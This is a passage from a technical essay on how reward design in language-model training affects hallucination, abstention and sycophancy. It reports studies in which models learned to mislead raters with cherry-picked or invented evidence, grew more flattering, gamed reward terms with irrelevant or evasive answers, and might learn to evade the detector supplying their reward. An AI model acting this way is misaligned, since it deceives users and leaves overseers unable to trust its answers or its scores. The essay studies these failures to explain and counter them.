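| Raters choose the better of two answers | none | both answers may be valid, or neither |
| A program compares the answer with a known one | validity query | works only where somebody already has the answer |
| A language model compares the answer with documents | fallible verifier | the documents may not cover the claim |
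| A detector trained on labelled answers | labelled negatives, then a fallible verifier | the labels cover other answers |
| A fixed score for "I don't know" | grade | carries no information about the facts |

### When the reward favours wrong answers

Raters can only reward correct answers if they recognise them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared raters' approval with actual correctness. A model based on Llama-2-7B read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right.

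After the language model was trained with a reward model based on general user preferences, raters approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, but the share of correct answers barely changed. On questions that the language model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 46.7 per cent of the earlier answers and 70.2 per cent of the later ones. The trained model cherry-picked or invented evidence for wrong answers. A second reward model, trained on ratings for this task, led to a similar rise in the acceptance of wrong answers, from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent.

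The same pattern appeared in programming, where the reward was 1 for passing the two simplest tests. Approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little gain in correctness, and the raters' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. The models were small and are now old, and raters with more time might have caught more errors.

The earlier arithmetic on verifiers used a fixed rate of accepting wrong answers, but here training raised that rate. Suppose that a model is right half of the time and raters accept 80 per cent of its correct answers. If the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent, the share of approved answers that are correct falls from 63 to 53 per cent. An error rate measured before training can therefore underestimate the error rate afterwards.

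Raters may also favour answers that agree with them. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), earlier research on Anthropic's preference data found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. The same paper reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

Shapira and colleagues work out when training makes such agreement, known as sycophancy, more common. Let g(y) be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. From the formula above, they derive

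$$\Pr_{\pi_\beta}[g=1]-\Pr_{\pi_0}[g=1]=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big).$$

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^{βr} than corrections do. If a model originally agrees with a false claim 30 per cent of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user, it will agree 54 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 76 per cent with β = 2.

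A reward that favours corrections on average can still increase agreement if the training is strong. Suppose that 70 per cent of the original answers are corrections, which earn 1 point each. Another 29 per cent are agreeing answers that earn nothing, and the remaining 1 per cent are very flattering agreeing answers that earn 5 points each. Agreement falls from 30 to 27 per cent when the training strength β is 0.2, but rises to 48 per cent at β = 1 and 98 per cent at β = 2. A short trial run could therefore suggest that the reward is safe even though longer training would make the model much worse.

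If a model almost never endorses the false belief before training, moderate training has little to amplify. Shapira and colleagues also show that the smallest change to the reward that prevents agreement from increasing is a penalty on agreeing answers. To apply it, developers need to detect both that a user's belief is false and that an answer endorses it, so the correction itself needs a source of information about validity.

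Automatic judges can also be poor measures of truth. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model Qwen3-8B to get higher scores from a language model for the overall quality of its answers. The share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9 to 65.4 per cent. In one of their examples, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

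An overall score can rise despite such a decline. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical system that retrieves evidence before it answers. Training that rewarded only the final outcome raised the system's combined quality score from 3.42 to 3.65 because its answers became more correct, relevant and consistent, but its score for factual support fell by 0.43. The system had learned to rely on memory even though it still retrieved evidence. When the researchers replaced that evidence with irrelevant text, its accuracy fell by only 5 points, compared with 17 for a system that was also trained to use its evidence.

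### Rewards for correct answers alone

Developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Rewards based on these checks are much more reliable than raters' preferences, but they usually give no credit for abstaining, so they encourage guessing, as right-or-wrong benchmarks do.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested models on mathematical problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement finetuning could reduce the rate at which models refused to answer these problems by more than 80 per cent. Making 10 per cent of the training problems unanswerable largely restored the refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

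In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models also made more false claims in long answers. Across six test sets, search results supported an average of 55.0 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's claims, but only 44.7 per cent of those made by DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it. The figures for Qwen-2.5-32B and its reasoning counterpart QwQ-32B were 51.4 and 38.3 per cent. The models in each pair differ in more than their rewards, so the comparison can't show what caused the gap. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) suggests that the cause may be rewards that depend only on the final answer and ignore errors in earlier steps.

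Other evidence is mixed. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites one study in which reinforcement learning reduced hallucination if it followed supervised training on good answers, and another in which it often increased hallucination even after such training.

### Separating wrong answers from abstentions

A simple remedy is to score abstentions above wrong answers during training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. It compares this with a binary reward, which gives −1 for abstentions as well as wrong answers.

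The difference matters most when none of the sampled answers is correct. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer and abstains once. Under the binary reward, both score −1, so the model learns nothing. Under the three-way reward, the abstention scores 0, which is above the average of −0.5, so the update makes abstaining more likely.

Wei and colleagues write that groups with at least one correct answer discourage abstention, but by their formula this holds only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones. In a group with one correct answer (+1), three wrong ones (−1 each) and one abstention (0), the average reward is −0.4, so the abstention still scores above average. The break-even point is therefore a 50 per cent chance of being right, as in an exam that adds one point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each error.

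They trained several models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B did on the test questions when it had access to retrieved documents. The second column gives a threshold calculated from the reward. When the model's chance of being right is above this threshold, answering earns more on average than abstaining.

| Training | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
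|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Imitation of correct answers | – | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Binary reward | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way, −0.5 for abstaining | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Three-way, 0 for abstaining | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Three-way, 0.5 for abstaining | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

As the threshold rule predicts, a higher reward for abstaining led to more abstentions, fewer errors and fewer correct answers. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they score the models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which exactly matches that training reward. If the final score also gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would beat the one trained with 0, by 51.6 points to 49.2.

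Without retrieved documents, the binary reward increased hallucination. On average over four question sets, Llama's share of wrong answers rose from 53.1 to 63.3 per cent, while its share of right answers rose only from 32.1 to 36.7 per cent. The three-way reward reduced wrong answers to 20.5 per cent and left right answers almost unchanged at 31.0 per cent. With the same reward, Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell more, from 61.4 to 12.9 per cent, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7 to 18.6 per cent.

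The result depended heavily on the checker. When Wei and colleagues used a simple set of rules instead of a language model to judge the answers, the trained model gave wrong answers to only 3.6 per cent of the CRAG questions. But its score of right minus wrong answers was −3.6, so it gave almost no right answers and abstained on about 96 per cent of the questions.

False rejections could explain such a collapse. If a checker accepts only 40 per cent of correct answers, even a model that is always right earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so it does better to abstain. Training that allows abstention can therefore teach a model to abstain on questions it could answer correctly, whereas in the earlier examples of drawing answers until a verifier accepts one, false rejections mainly increase the number of samples needed.

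### Checking long answers against documents

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and no single reference answer covers them all. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each and asks a language model whether the results support it. Their reward for an answer with T claims, of which F have support, is

$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf 1[\text{better than the original model's answer}].$$

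The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance, which another language model judges. λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance.

A model can exploit any one of these terms. Precision alone favours a short answer with one safe claim. Detail and precision together favour a long list of true but irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration lawyer, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

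The table shows averages over six test sets for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the share of answers that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred to those of the original model.

| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
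| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The most precise model was also the least helpful. As their main result, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the model trained for precision and relevance, without the detail term. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer while supported claims increased, so the model did not improve simply by writing less. The evaluation was entirely automatic, with no human validation. They estimate from earlier work that having a person check the claims would cost about 4 dollars per answer.

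Chen, Asai and colleagues use a cruder reward. They retrieve documents related to the prompt and the answer, then use a language model to check whether the answer contradicts them. An answer scores 0 if it contains any contradiction, however many correct claims it also contains, and 1 otherwise. An abstention scores 1 because it contradicts nothing.

In tests on biographies and on subjects that real users ask about, this reward reduced the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9 to 37.5 per cent. A reward based on VeriScore reduced it to 40.6 per cent. The larger difference was in general quality. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to varied instructions, the original model scored 54.7, the model with the binary reward 53.9 and the one with the VeriScore reward 42.2. (That version of the VeriScore reward apparently had no separate term for relevance, which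 the other team had found necessary.)

Biographies became much shorter, with the average number of claims falling from 30.0 to 13.6, but the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model also learned to abstain on short questions. The table, calculated from the published rates, shows the results per 100 questions for PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

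| Test | Right before | Wrong before | Right after | Wrong after | Abstains after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20 | 71 | 18 | 27 | 55 |
| GPQA | 49 | 50 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

On PopQA, training removed about 44 wrong answers and only 2 right ones. On GPQA, it removed 22 wrong answers and 5 right ones, which is a worse tradeoff but still worthwhile if errors do much harm.

This reward gives the model no incentive to answer, because abstaining always earns 1 and an answer earns 1 only if it passes the check. It corresponds to a threshold of 100 per cent in the previous section's exam. The penalty for departing from the original model therefore has to keep the model from always abstaining. In one comparison, a weak penalty led to brief, uninformative answers, and tripling it prevented this. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if the score on any general benchmark fell by more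 than 10 per cent, which helps to explain why the model kept its other skills.

Later work, including *Only Say What You Know* (2026), uses both kinds of reward as baselines. Other researchers have added their own protections against evasive answers. For example, the reward in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a penalty based on the relevance and density of the information.

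### A detector as the source of the reward

Searching the web to check every claim is expensive. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) replaced the search with probes on a language model's hidden states. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled claims in answers by Gemma-3-12B, and the probes learned to predict these labels.

One pair of probes finds claims and flags those that are probably false. The model then has to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and another pair of probes scores the result. Computing these rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with search.

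Prasad and colleagues reduced hallucination by 58 per cent, but most of that reduction requires the probes to keep running after training. The trained model made 10 per cent fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 percentage points came from inserting corrections into an answer as the model wrote it, which led to fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The last 13 points came from the corrections themselves, each chosen from 32 attempts.

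The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so its own improvement did not come from making fewer claims. With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59.1. The probes caught 56 per cent of the remaining false claims. The model corrected 22 per cent of those caught, retracted 36 per cent and mishandled the other 42 per cent.

Training against a detector can teach a model to evade it. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by computing the rewards with probes on the hidden states of the original model, whose weights did not change. A separate grader with web search confirmed that hallucination fell, so the improvement was not limited to the probes' scores. But this grader used the same prompts and tools as the one that labelled the training data, so any systematic error in them would affect both. The researchers add that longer training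 might still lead to evasion.

### Hallucination rates of released models

A model's hallucination rate means little without a description of the test and its rules for abstaining. Before training, 76 per cent of Qwen3-8B's claims in biographies were false, compared with 48 per cent of its claims about subjects from user conversations. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 17.3 per cent of questions on HotpotQA, which requires combining two facts, and to 43.3 per cent on MuSiQue, which requires longer chains of facts.

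Averaged over the four question sets, the rate was 32.7 per cent for OpenAI's o3, 28.3 per cent for GPT-5 and 21.0 per cent for a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained with the three-way reward. But the Llama model was right only about 51 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for GPT-5, so GPT-5 still had the higher score for right minus wrong answers.

System cards and benchmarks do not settle the matter because they use different measures, such as the net score for Claude Opus 4.6 and the AA-Omniscience hallucination rates described earlier. The AA-Omniscience rates appear to leave out the questions a model gets right. If so, a model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100 per cent.

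### How far the theorems apply

According to the formal results, training on positive examples alone will leave errors that training on examples labelled correct or incorrect can remove, and the experiments broadly support this. Training Llama to imitate the correct answers in CRAG raised its share of wrong answers from 43.5 to 49.3 per cent, whereas training it with rewards that penalised errors lowered that share.

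Checking a model's current outputs, as the 2018 algorithm does, also seems to work better than relying on labels from an earlier version. Wei and colleagues compared their method, which trains on fresh samples, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of better and worse answers. On average over four question sets, Llama gave 51.1 per cent wrong answers after DPO and 18.8 per cent after their method. Collecting new pairs after each round lowered DPO's rate to 31.7 per cent after three rounds, but it rose to 42.8 per cent after the fourth.

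Fresh samples had a much smaller advantage over fixed pairs in the experiments of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Training on fixed pairs chosen for precision produced 67.8 per cent supported claims, while training on fresh samples rewarded for precision produced 69.7 per cent.

The theorems assume correct labels, but the labels in these experiments can be wrong. No document collection lists every truth, so each reward needs a rule for claims that the documents don't cover. VeriScore counts such claims as unsupported, so it may penalise a true but obscure fact, while the contradiction check accepts them, so it may reward an obscure fabrication. Applied to the missing-number list, VeriScore's rule rejects every number that has not appeared, and the contradiction check's rule accepts every number that nobody has labelled invalid. Either rule can work in the limit if the right evidence eventually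 arrives, but training ends long before that.

The theorems also assume that a suitable target is available, such as a fully valid model in the family. A neural network can be almost fully valid by nearly always abstaining, so a nearly valid model exists, but it may be useless. The 2018 algorithm avoids useless models by measuring coverage on true examples. Reinforcement learning instead penalises distance from the original model, which is a weaker safeguard.

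The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the old one. If a model drops half of its original outputs, by probability, and keeps the rest in the same proportions, the divergence is only log 2, or about 0.69. Chen, Asai and colleagues multiplied the divergence by 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, so this change would reduce the reward by about 0.0007. The model would still score higher overall if dropping those outputs raised the share of accepted answers by a tenth of a percentage point. Counting correct claims per answer might not reveal the lost variety, because a model can give detailed answers that are all alike.

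Training also used far less feedback than the general bounds require. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used about 4,000 prompts with four answers each, so their program checked about 16,000 answers. If each of the model's 8 billion weights has 16 bits, the bound for the 2018 algorithm is nearly 900 trillion queries, using the earlier tolerances and ignoring constants. The bound covers the worst case, in which one label may carry no information about other errors. Training succeeded with less because a real model's errors have a pattern that the model can learn.

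The ideal formula for training treats each prompt separately. If a model originally answers a question correctly 20 per cent of the time, abstains 5 per cent and is wrong 75 per cent, strong training with the contradiction check would make it answer correctly 80 per cent of the time and abstain the other 20 per cent. The model would learn the fact, but only because the checker had repeatedly judged answers to that question.

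The model has no fact-check verdicts on new questions. When Chen, Asai and colleagues told their trained model to answer every PopQA question, its accuracy was 20.6 per cent, compared with 20.2 before training. The model had learned almost no new facts that helped it on the test, but it had become much better at recognising when it was likely to be wrong. This ability also transferred between datasets. After Wei and colleagues trained a Llama model only on CRAG, its wrong answers on HotpotQA with retrieved documents fell from 49.0 to 14.9 per cent. Its correct answers rose from 44.6 to 52.3 per cent, but the documents could supply facts that the model had never learned.
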